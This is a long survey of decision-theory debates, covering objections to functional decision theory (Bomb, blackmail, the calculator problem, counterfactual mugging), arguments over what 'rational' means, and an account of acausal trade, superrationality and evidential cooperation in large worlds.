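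### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* presents a dilemma in which the choice of version matters. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, one as guard and the other as inmate. Each copy learns its own role but can't communicate with the other. The guard's payoffs are one point higher throughout. Before learning her role, the agent is equally likely to get either one, so she can compare four policies.

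| If guard | If inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| cooperate | defect | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| defect | cooperate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| defect | defect | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The agent would commit in advance to cooperating in both roles. But if she follows the rule printed in the 2017 paper and finds that she is the guard, she sets the node for the guard's decision and holds fixed the separate node for the inmate's decision. Defecting then gains her 2 points if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect. This happens even if both nodes depend on some deeper computation, because the do operator cuts the link between that computation and the node she sets.

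Yudkowsky and Soares had criticized CDT for advising agents to stop using it. The post applies the same criticism to FDT, since an agent who expected to play this game would want to follow a different rule.

A commenter answered by quoting the footnote about policies. An agent who chooses a complete policy picks the first row of the table, and both copies cooperate. The poster agreed, added a note limiting the claim to the paper's formulation, and was somewhat disappointed that the main formula left out such an important distinction. Dai had already found the same fault in UDT1, using an example in which two copies must give different answers, and had fixed it the same way.

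Under the elimination test, which drops the name "FDT", both sides agree that an agent who sets her answer for one role at a time will defect, that an agent who chooses answers for both roles together will cooperate, and that the second agent does better. They had disagreed only about which rule the name referred to. Someone who had learned FDT from Yudkowsky's introduction would have rejected the post's title at once, while someone who had only the paper's numbered equations would have accepted it. Still, the post correctly identified a flaw in the printed rule.

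### MacAskill's two calculators

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact settles which function a physical system computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one −5.

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people in the other country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines gives a reason to prefer either interpretation. If he is right, nothing determines whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one box under one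 interpretation and two boxes under the other.

He adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical system computes a function if its states can be matched to the steps of computing it, and very many systems can be matched to very many computations. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

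Demski concedes that this is a big challenge and that a successful account must avoid the consequence about the economy. He suggests that counterfactuals might belong to the agent's view of the world, as probabilities do for a Bayesian, although he grants that less indeterminacy would still be better. He also has a reason to look for an account, though not the account itself, in his view that he needs facts about computation for other purposes, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on what computations it carries out.

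*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) revived the calculator objection, and a commenter there answered it more directly. Knowing what one calculator displays helps you work out what the other displays, and that is all the agent needs. While she is still deciding, she doesn't know her own output, but she can suppose that it is "one box" and see what she can then infer about the forecast. The predictor's notation doesn't matter. This reply handles the minus signs well, since you can infer from a display of 5 that the other calculator shows −5 under either interpretation. It probably handles the economy too. If the agent could match the economy to her algorithm only by already knowing her output, she would learn nothing new from the match.

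Taken alone, the calculators seem to raise a question about the words "same algorithm". Both sides can agree, without using those words, about what each machine displays and what someone could infer from it. But they still have to say which inferences count. The 2026 post argues that if any statistical inference counts, FDT becomes an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a predictor checks whether an agent following this version of FDT has a gene that is strongly correlated with taking two boxes. Learning that her procedure outputs "one box" is evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box, even though the predictor paid no attention to her reasoning.

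The post also considers counting only inferences about other algorithms, and changes the smoking lesion to show why this fails. In the new version, the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks people for it, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. Refraining is now evidence about what another algorithm did, so the agent refrains, which is the answer supporters of FDT wanted to avoid.

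The commenter replied that he was relying on proof, not correlation. In his example, the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Her program is written in C, and the twin's is in a language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. She supposes that her procedure cooperates in her situation. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, the record is still valid, so the procedure also cooperates in the twin's situation. Translating between the two languages never changes what a program does, so she can conclude without statistics that the twin cooperates too.

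An argument like this needs an exact translation between the two programs. The 2026 post discusses a predictor whose algorithm is reliable but only resembles the agent's. The agent can't prove that a different output from her would change his forecast. If she relies on proof alone, she holds the forecast fixed and takes both boxes. If she also uses correlations, she takes one box, but then she needs a reason not to use them in the gene case too. MacAskill doubts there is a principled place to draw the line, while Demski hopes that a theory of logical counterfactuals will provide one. They can state this disagreement without the words "FDT" or "algorithm", and it affects how many boxes the agent should take.

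## What "rational" means: the argument with academic philosophers, 2018 to 2026

The philosophers who have examined FDT most closely would still reject it even if there were a complete theory of logical counterfactuals and everyone agreed on what FDT recommends. They reject it because in some simple cases it recommends an act that the agent knows will leave her worse off. Its supporters accept this and maintain that the act is rational. The two sides have been arguing since 2018, and they may not mean the same thing by "rational".

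### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He published his objections on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer offers to keep a woman's ruinous secret for a single payment of $1. His predictions of who will pay are extremely accurate but not perfect. She is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so she gains no useful reputation by refusing. FDT recommends that she refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmailer has already approached her, and she can no longer avoid that.

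Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a more neutral-looking argument. They claim that FDT achieves more utility than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Those who refuse do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. He thinks it makes sense for an engineer to count that when deciding what kind of agent to build. But then which kind does better depends on the environment, since someone might offer followers of FDT worse options than everyone else.

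Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such persecution by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz doubts that this helps, because each party reads "depends" differently. A causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often beat FDT. Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. Selfish followers of CDT generally do best on this test, but he concedes that he can't prove it is the right one.

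He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and has a better life. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here, but there is a strange one. Families that follow FDT continue while those that follow CDT die out, so FDT does better if never being born counts as a bad result.

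### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives an example with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

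Before the prediction, an agent disposed to take Left even on seeing a bomb has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent disposed to take Right is almost certain to pay $100. If burning to death would be as bad for her as losing D dollars, the first disposition has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, which is less than $100 as long as D is less than 10²⁶. If D were 10 billion, the expected cost would be a hundred-trillionth of a dollar.

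After she has seen the bomb, there is nothing left to average.

| Her response to seeing the bomb | Judged before the prediction | Judged after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death | certain to burn to death |
| Take Right | almost certain to lose $100 | certain to lose $100 |

FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent knows what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most utility. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and she has none. He expects the reply that a good reasoner is never completely certain of such things, and answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. (A real person in this position should probably suspect that someone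 had lied to her about the predictor's record, but the case stipulates that the record is genuine.)

A commenter, evidently Wei Dai, pointed out that it matters whether the *simulated* agent sees a bomb, which the description leaves out. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the agent's best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor will then almost always foresee Left and leave the box empty. She errs in one case in 10²⁴, and then the agent sees the bomb and pays $100, so the policy costs 10⁻²² dollars on average. UDT recommends this policy, and MacAskill does not object to it. Bomb is a counterexample only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too, because then the agent's response to a bomb determines whether there is one.

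Demski accepts that version and defends taking Left. He compares an agent who regrets her policy when she sees the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and complains that the bet now looks irrational. He is applying the same standard he uses for UDT, which is expected value under the probabilities given in the problem. He also thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents get into it, so that we can judge a way of choosing by how it fares across everyone who enters. This is a good rule for testing designs, but it is less clearly a reason for the person in front of the bomb, who already knows how her own case turned out. Unlike the gambler who has already lost, she also still has a choice to make.

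MacAskill replied to an earlier version of Demski's criterion with a case about sandwiches. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado has now tasted both fillings and found that she prefers hummus. If she judges by her earlier probabilities, she seems to have to order avocado. This objection fails because the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" does better by those probabilities than "order avocado regardless", so an updateless agent orders hummus. Dai's agent at the urn could respond to the balls she saw for the same reason.

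### Judging the act and judging the person

MacAskill suspects that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the other king, but good players choose their early moves by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too soon. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and also that people should almost never lie, without calculating the consequences each time. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, and then to call an act rational if that procedure produces it.

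MacAskill proposes to answer both questions separately. On his Global CDT, one can evaluate acts, dispositions, rules or anything else, and the right one of each kind is the one that causes the highest expected utility. Defecting can then be the right *act* in a prisoner's dilemma while the right *sort of person to be* is someone who cooperates. Being a cooperator is better if, for example, the dilemmas recur or other people can tell what she is like. Like the causal theorists who defend a disposition to one-box, he sees no contradiction here, because acts and dispositions are different things.

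Global CDT gives a similar split in Bomb. Taking Right is the right act, but when the predictor ran the simulation, it was best to be someone who would take Left. Demski noticed that one can also evaluate the output an algorithm gives to a particular input. Left is the best output even by causal standards, since changing the output would also change what the simulation did. MacAskill and Demski could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which one the agent should follow when choosing a box. Under Global CDT, she should follow the score for the act, but the theory gives a supporter of FDT no new reason to accept this.

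MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because the best one depends on the world. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child followed something else. A human brain also couldn't carry out the calculations that any of these theories require, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules.

Demski replied that the theories are not symmetrical. Under CDT or EDT, an agent should adopt FDT for many later problems, while under FDT she should keep it. (The case of the guard and the inmate is an exception for the rule as Yudkowsky and Soares printed it, but not for the version that chooses policies.) But a theory can be correct about which acts are rational even if it implies that people should stop following it, as many philosophers think is true of utilitarianism. A forum commenter sympathetic to CDT said the choice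 was between two attractive principles. One is that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse, and the other is that a correct theory should not imply that people should abandon it. No theory can satisfy both in a world with good predictors, so he gave up the second and admitted that he was relying only on intuition.

### Richer at which stage?

*You're Not One "You"*, a forum post by a writer who prefers EDT, gives the most careful criticism of the argument from performance. It uses a small version of counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent a fair coin toss. On heads, she gets $2, but only if the predictor expects that she would have paid $1 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she can either pay the dollar or walk away.

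In a second version, three people share the roles. Alice decides whether to accept the game. Bob gets the $2 on heads if the predictor expects Clare to pay on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Alice and Bob both want Clare to pay. When the coin lands tails, Clare refuses, and few people would call her irrational. The post suggests that the agent before the toss, the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails are related much as Alice, Bob and Clare are. We call all three "you" because they usually want the same things, though in the coin toss they don't.

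| Whose result counts | If she is someone who pays | If she is someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent before the toss | +$0.50 on average | $0 |
| The agent who sees heads | +$2 | $0 |
| The agent who sees tails | −$1 | $0 |

A supporter of FDT concludes from the first row that paying is rational, because payers end up richer. But the dispute is about whether the agent who sees tails should go by the first row or the third, so using the first row to settle it assumes the answer. The post adds that a follower of EDT also argues in a circle if she claims that her theory does best for every agent given everything that agent knows.

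Readers noticed that the researcher Caspar Oesterheld had already made the general point in a post on the lack of performance metrics for comparing CDT and EDT. Each theory defines expected value in its own way and does best by its own definition. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "theory X is better than theory Y" could mean. If one imagines a miracle that overrides the agent's nature at the moment of choice, CDT does better in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle doesn't change the forecast. If one compares people who in fact make one choice with people who in fact make the other, EDT does better more or less by definition. Other meanings concern which theory people adopt, or which theory programmers build into machines. The anti-realism post concludes that once someone picks a meaning, there is nothing left to debate. That is too strong, because picking a meaning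 can leave hard questions about which theory meets the standard. One reader compared the search for a better theory to the search for better concepts in chemistry, which also began without an agreed standard.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* offers a common standard. An official who can influence how a whole population makes decisions, for instance through education, should promote the theory d with the highest E(U(d)), where U(d) is the utility that would result if the population's decision theory were set to d. This puts every theory on one scale, which the theories' own accounts of expected value do not. But the ranking reflects the official's position, so Clare could agree with it and still keep her dollar.

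A commenter on *You're Not One "You"* raised a case that is harder for the view that everything depends on the stage to handle. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if he expects that she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays finishes with $9,900 either way, and someone who always refuses finishes with nothing. Now the payer does better in all three rows. Yet an agent who has seen tails and intervenes on her own act still refuses, because paying on tails costs her $100 and doesn't affect what the predictor expects of her on heads. So to settle the matter, one has to choose both a stage and whether to compare different kinds of people or the acts open to one person whose circumstances are already settled.

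### What everyone accepts about the hitchhiker

An interviewer asked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, why philosophers had shown so little interest in updateless theories. He answered that the disagreement about updatelessness, unlike the one between CDT and EDT, is largely semantic. In his view, the parties differ over which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right" because they have different ideas about what decision theory is for. Someone building an AI system wants to know how it should choose, and Christiano thinks there is hardly any disagreement on that question. Causal theorists would not recommend building a machine that follows CDT, because building one has bad consequences and is therefore the wrong choice by CDT's own standard.

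Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates the idea. Suppose the traveler values her life at $1,000,000, the driver wants $10,000, and he correctly identifies 99% of the people who would pay and 99% of those who would not.

| | Average result, judged in the desert | Result, judged in town |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who pays | 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100 | $990,000 |
| Someone who refuses | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

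Before she sets out, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all want the traveler to be someone who pays. They would all advise her to take a pill that made her pay or sign a contract that forced her to, and if she were sending a robot across the desert, they would all program it to pay. They disagree only once she reaches the cash machine, where followers of CDT and EDT would advise a traveler who isn't bound to pay to keep the $10,000. Even there, a causal theorist can be glad to see her pay, since it means she was the kind of person the driver rescues.

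A self-described skeptic of updateless theories confirmed on a forum that he would not build a machine that consistently followed CDT, and said he knew a few other people sympathetic to CDT who wouldn't either. The sample is small, but it fits what Christiano's account predicts. The skeptic's explanation, which was close to MacAskill's, was that philosophers use "CDT" for a claim about what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers use it for a procedure that a machine could run. He thought philosophers had understandably taken FDT for a claim about rationality, since Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "normative principle".

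A defender of FDT in the same discussion rejected this division of labor. He argued that the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, and saw no reason why the standard for a good decision should differ between brains and machines. But a causal theorist can apply a single standard to both, and conclude that both should have a disposition to pay and that both act irrationally when they pay. His other point is stronger. If technology made it easy to copy people, followers of CDT would defect against their copies and followers of FDT would cooperate, so the two sides disagree about more than wording.

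Christiano himself seems to act on the updateless view. As a first approximation, he recommends considering what would have happened if other people had believed that you would decide as you do. For example, someone thinking of revealing a secret should consider that her friends would not have told her if they had expected her to reveal it. He also noted that the dispute might concern facts, since a traveler at the cash machine could wonder whether she is really in town or is only part of the driver's reasoning about her.

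### Values tied to one person

If she might be in the driver's head, it matters whether she cares what happens to the traveler outside it. Wei Dai took up this issue when a forum commenter argued, much as Christiano had, that the debate over which theory is more "rational" is mostly semantic. The commenter thought that defenders of CDT in cases like Bomb care only about the copy they find themselves to be, while defenders of FDT care equally about all their copies. Dai thought this explained much of why UDT seems counterintuitive, but he disagreed that the debate was mostly semantic, writing that "there are definitely some substantial issues here."

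Philosophers call values of the first sort indexical, because they depend on words like "I", "here" and "now". Dai explains that UDT can't accommodate them because its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is you. An updateless agent may value one copy above another, but she must fix those values in advance and can't change them when she finds out which copy she is.

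In the version of Bomb where the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she has indexical values, and so cares only about herself, she reasons that the simulation will vanish whatever she picks and that Left will burn the person, so she picks Right. If she cares about the person outside the simulation, she picks Left, because a simulation that picks Left saves that person $100. She is also almost certainly the simulation if she is disposed to take Left, since the real person would then see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. The two agents can agree about every fact and probability and still choose different boxes. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, someone objected that even a selfish agent would have committed herself to Left before opening her eyes. Someone, evidently Dai, replied that she had made no such commitment,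 and that he did not know how to answer her unless indexical values are somehow mistaken.

Indexical values cause problems even without predictors. In one forum example, a person is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the two will choose between a scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, he has an even chance of being either one. He expects half a scoop if the chooser is selfish and a whole scoop if the chooser is generous, so he wants the chooser to be generous. Once he learns that he is the chooser, generosity gets him nothing. Dai thinks that people seem to have such values and that what to do about them is a big open problem. Telling people to follow CDT doesn't solve it, because a CDT follower who could rewrite her own mind would have a reason to remove both CDT and the indexical values.

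But values can't explain the whole dispute. A critic of Dai's concession pointed out that a follower of FDT who faces an exact copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma need not care about the copy, because she cooperates to shorten her own prison sentence. The commenter who had started the exchange agreed, and limited his claim to cases such as Bomb and the transparent boxes.

Schwarz argued that an agent can follow CDT and still cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin's sentence as much as its own. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who both confess serve five years each, two who stay silent serve one each, and if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. For an agent who wants to minimize the total years served, silence is better if her twin is silent (two years against ten) and no worse if her twin confesses (ten either way). Similarly,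 a person proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will rarely be blackmailed. Schwarz would build an agent with values like these for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

### The 2026 exchange

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog restarted the argument in June 2026, in the same post that revived MacAskill's calculator objection. He insists that decision theories are about which decisions are wise at the time one makes them, not about which dispositions are worth having or how to program an AI. He tells anyone interested only in the last two questions to stop presenting FDT as a rival to the philosophers' theories.

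In Bentham's Bulldog's most vivid case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he foresees that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, and Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since the chance that you are awake is already 100%. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $10,000. Many people who would pay the driver will balk at cutting off the leg, which suggests that paying appeals to them partly out of gratitude or a wish to keep their side of a bargain. A causal theorist can also accept those reasons, as things the traveler values.

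Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT doesn't reliably make people richer. A government might torture everyone who believes in it, or a predictor might give a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A commenter called the first sort of example worthless, because one can invent a persecutor for any theory. He had already replied that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. But the two cases differ, because Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, even out of superstition, whereas the government punishes people for a belief however they act. This makes "fair" less arbitrary than he allows, but it doesn't show that success in fair problems makes an act rational.

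Bentham's Bulldog responds to the suggestion that you might be the simulation by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, while you know that you are. A commenter replied that if you can use this difference in deciding, the simulation lacks something that affects your choice and will predict you badly. The reply seems right for an accurate simulation, which would also conclude that it was conscious and make the same choice. The same commenter agreed that FDT fits poorly with indexical selfishness but said he wasn't selfish in that way, because if he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside it to be happy. Another reader objected to the definition of decision theory and told Bentham's Bulldog that he was welcome to "define your way to victory."

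*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a sequence of forum posts from July 2026, proposes accepting the philosophers' use of "rational". It argues that the practical recommendations of the forum's theories arise more naturally from an uncontroversial framework called "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that it is sometimes good to bind oneself in advance. The commitment theorist therefore commits now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. This leaves decision theory to study which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver and takes Left despite the bomb, and need not claim that either act is rational.

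Some readers doubted that they could do it. One said he would give up a few hundred dollars to honor an earlier self's commitment but would not burn to death for it, and he accepted that he would therefore do worse in certain contrived situations. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran was more sympathetic. He thinks CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about decision algorithms, and that Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act.

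Yudkowsky replied that both descriptions misunderstand the theory. He argued that a follower of CDT who makes a grand commitment does not become a follower of FDT. Suppose someone makes an exact copy of her on Monday, she considers committing herself on Tuesday, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma on Friday. Nothing she does on Tuesday can affect the copy, so by causal standards she should commit to defecting and gain $1,000. If the copying happens on Wednesday instead, the copy will inherit her commitment, so she should commit to cooperating. FDT recommends cooperating in both cases. The proposal's author answered that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet predicted anyone accurately enough to distinguish the two commitments. That may be true today, but the author thereby concedes that the theories differ.

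Dai objected to giving up the word "rational", which he considers part of the vocabulary of what one should do. He was unwilling to concede that we should make our future selves irrational without first ruling out a more elegant account, on which one should always do what is rational. The author was willing to speak of two facets of rationality instead, and had never regarded commitment theory as the final answer. The sequence goes on to argue that the forum's full view needs metaphysical commitments, and defends them.

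### Without the word "rational"

If nobody may use the word "rational", much of this argument disappears. Schwarz, MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog can agree with FDT's supporters that travelers who would pay mostly survive the desert and travelers who would refuse mostly don't. FDT's supporters can agree that if we hold fixed the traveler's arrival in town, she is $10,000 better off walking away. Schwarz later introduced terms that can describe this gap without the word "rational". A plan is choosable if the agent would select it when offered a choice among complete plans, and implementable if she would also select each step when she came to it. For a follower of CDT, "pay the driver in town" is choosable in the desert but not implementable at the cash machine. Schwarz himself found that an attractive form of CDT allows such gaps. Both sides can accept this description of the case, and to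 this extent Christiano is right.

Yudkowsky would design an agent to cooperate with the copy made on Monday, but a causal theorist designing the same agent on Tuesday would have it defect. They therefore disagree about what to build, the question on which everyone was supposed to agree. The dispute over indexical values also remains, because two people can stop using the word "rational" and still want different things when they learn which copy they are.

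At the cash machine, one traveler pays and another keeps her money. Each can describe both columns of the table correctly, and each thinks the other should have done the opposite. This "should" may be one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts, in which case the disagreement is not merely verbal. Philosophers also disagree about it among themselves, not only with forum writers. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys philosophers' arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, which means carrying out a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. Some of these arguments, like MacAskill's, begin by evaluating acts separately from ways of deliberating. They then defend acting on the beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against what the agent now prefers, whereas MacAskill advises the traveler to keep her money.

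## Acausal trade, superrationality and ECL: one idea or several

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver takes the traveler to town because he expects her to pay him once they arrive. By 2010, forum writers were using "acausal trade" for similar bargains between agents who, unlike the driver and the traveler, may never interact, perhaps because they live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Some writers also applied the term to cooperation between exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma, which Hofstadter would have called superrational. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed what its supporters now call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). People still disagree about whether these are different ideas or one idea with several names.

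### The wiki entry

The phrase "acausal trade" was already in use in LessWrong discussions in 2010. It appeared in the title of a post, "AI-Box Experiment—The Acausal Trade Argument" (8 July 2011), listed under the wiki's entry *Acausal Trade*. The idea may be older than the phrase. In one forum thread, a participant asked whether all sufficiently intelligent agents, in all possible worlds, should "do a global trade" and adopt a single set of compromise preferences. In another, someone worried about how the partners would find each other among so many possibilities.

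The wiki entry on acausal trade dates from March 2012, and Joshua Fox wrote most of it. The text that LessWrong's staff republished in September 2020 as *Gems from the Wiki* defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting "by predicting what the other wants and doing it". The agents might be unable to communicate or affect each other, and might have no direct evidence that the other exists. The June 2025 version has the same definition, and the edits in between mostly tidied the wording.

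A parallel entry on another forum's wiki changed more. In December 2020 it defined acausal trade as cooperation between agents who can predict each other's decisions accurately enough. That would include two business partners who know each other well, so an editor added in 2021 that the agents cannot causally affect each other. In 2023 another editor adopted LessWrong's phrase about predicting what the other *wants*, which he found clearer. But a self-interested agent who knows what a stranger wants has no reason to provide it unless the stranger's help somehow depends on hers. The older wording at least hinted at this dependence, and the new phrase leaves it out.

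Fox connects acausal trade to superrationality in two ways that don't fit together. He first says that Drescher's approach needs agents who are at least similar, and that acausal trade goes "one step beyond this" because its agents need not be. Later, he lists similarity as one way trading partners might predict each other, and argues that an agent should cooperate because her decision is strong evidence of what the other will do. Cooperation between two copies because they are alike is therefore a forerunner of acausal trade in one part of the entry and an example of it in another. A reader of the entry's 2020 version complained that it was confusing and "full of dubious assertions".

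### Help that depends on a prediction

The two explanations in the entry describe different mechanisms, and a small prisoner's dilemma can show the difference. Ann and Ben can't communicate, and each can spend $1 to give the other $3. If both help, each gains $2. If neither helps, each gets nothing. If only one helps, that one loses $1 and the other gains $3.

In the first mechanism, Ben predicts Ann's choice and helps only if he expects her to help. Ann knows this, and knows that his prediction is right 80% of the time, whichever choice she makes. If she helps, she has an 80% chance of receiving $3, so she expects $2.40 − $1 = $1.40. If she refuses, she has a 20% chance that he wrongly expected help, which is worth $0.60, so she helps. More generally, if his accuracy is a, helping is worth 3a − 1 dollars and refusing is worth 3(1 − a) dollars, so helping is better for her when a is more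 than two thirds.

Ben has a reason to make his help conditional on Ann's, because if he helped regardless, she could keep her dollar and still collect $3. But his condition influences her choice only if she can work out that he has it. When both make their help conditional, each has to predict the other's prediction of their own prediction, and two agents who tried to do this by simulating each other in full would never finish.

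Proofs offer a way out. Suppose Ann and Ben are programs that can read each other's code, and each helps if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both help, each would find it, and both would help. The programs can prove this conditional themselves, and Löb's theorem then yields a proof that both do help. (The same theorem causes the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.)

### Choices that are evidence of each other

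In the second mechanism, Ann and Ben reach decisions in similar ways, so her choice is evidence about his. Neither has to predict the other's choice or make help conditional on it. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Ben helps if she does, and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Helping is then worth $2.10 − $1 = $1.10 to her and refusing is worth $0.90, so she helps. She doesn't need to be confident that he will help. With these payoffs, his chance of helping only has to be more than 33⅓ percentage points higher if she helps than if she doesn't.

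| | Chance that Ben helps if Ann helps | Chance that Ben helps if she refuses | Value of helping | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He predicts her with 80% accuracy | 80% | 20% | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| He predicts her with 60% accuracy | 60% | 40% | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| He thinks much as she does | 70% | 30% | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| He is generous, and thinks differently | 95% | 90% | $1.85 | $2.70 |

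In every row, helping is worthwhile when the difference between the two chances is more than k/b, where k is what the helper loses and b is what the other person gains. An agent who treats her own act as an intervention refuses to help in every row, because she holds Ben's choice fixed.

### From MSR to ECL

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies the second mechanism across the multiverse. It starts with a version of Hofstadter's experiment in which twenty players each receive a letter asking them to choose C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives the chooser $5. If all choose C, each gets $38; if all choose D, each gets $5. Unlike Hofstadter's letter, this one tells the players that the organizer picked them because they reason alike about odd problems.

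Suppose that if a player chooses C, each of the other 19 players is more likely to choose C by some amount c. She gives up $5 and expects an extra 19 × $2 × c, or $38c, so C pays if c is above 5/38, about 13%. With only one other player, C could never pay. With a million others, c would need to be only 0.00025%. This is why the size of the world matters. Oesterheld thinks people on Earth usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide, so superrationality rarely matters here. But a large enough universe probably contains a great many agents who think about such problems as we do.

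We can't send these agents anything, but if they care about what happens in our part of the universe, we can benefit them by promoting their values here. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a place where little of it is left. She can produce one more unit of value by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who value things such as art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who values art already has plenty of it and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, her choice to promote the other agent's values is evidence that the other agent will promote hers.

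Oesterheld called this "multiverse-wide superrationality", or MSR, and used "multiverse" for any universe large enough to contain many agents. He also loosened the meaning of "superrational". Hofstadter's superrational players had to know that they were all rational, but in Oesterheld's usage, an agent who reasons this way calls another agent superrational if their decisions correlate. He says the "super" signals inclusiveness, as in "superorganism".

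*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) relegates the old name to a footnote. The new name describes the mechanism and avoids a word with at least three readings. However, "evidential" might suggest that only followers of EDT should accept the argument, whereas Oesterheld had tried to stay neutral among the theories that favor cooperating with similar agents.

Treutlein's formal model corrects a simplification in the arithmetic above. Oesterheld's twenty players care only about their own bank balances, but someone who cares about suffering everywhere also loses when distant agents *with her own values* compromise. In a large world, these gains and losses far outweigh anything that she does herself. So compromise pays, by her standards, if

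(share of agents with other values) × (what each gives her values) > (share with her values) × (what each gives up).

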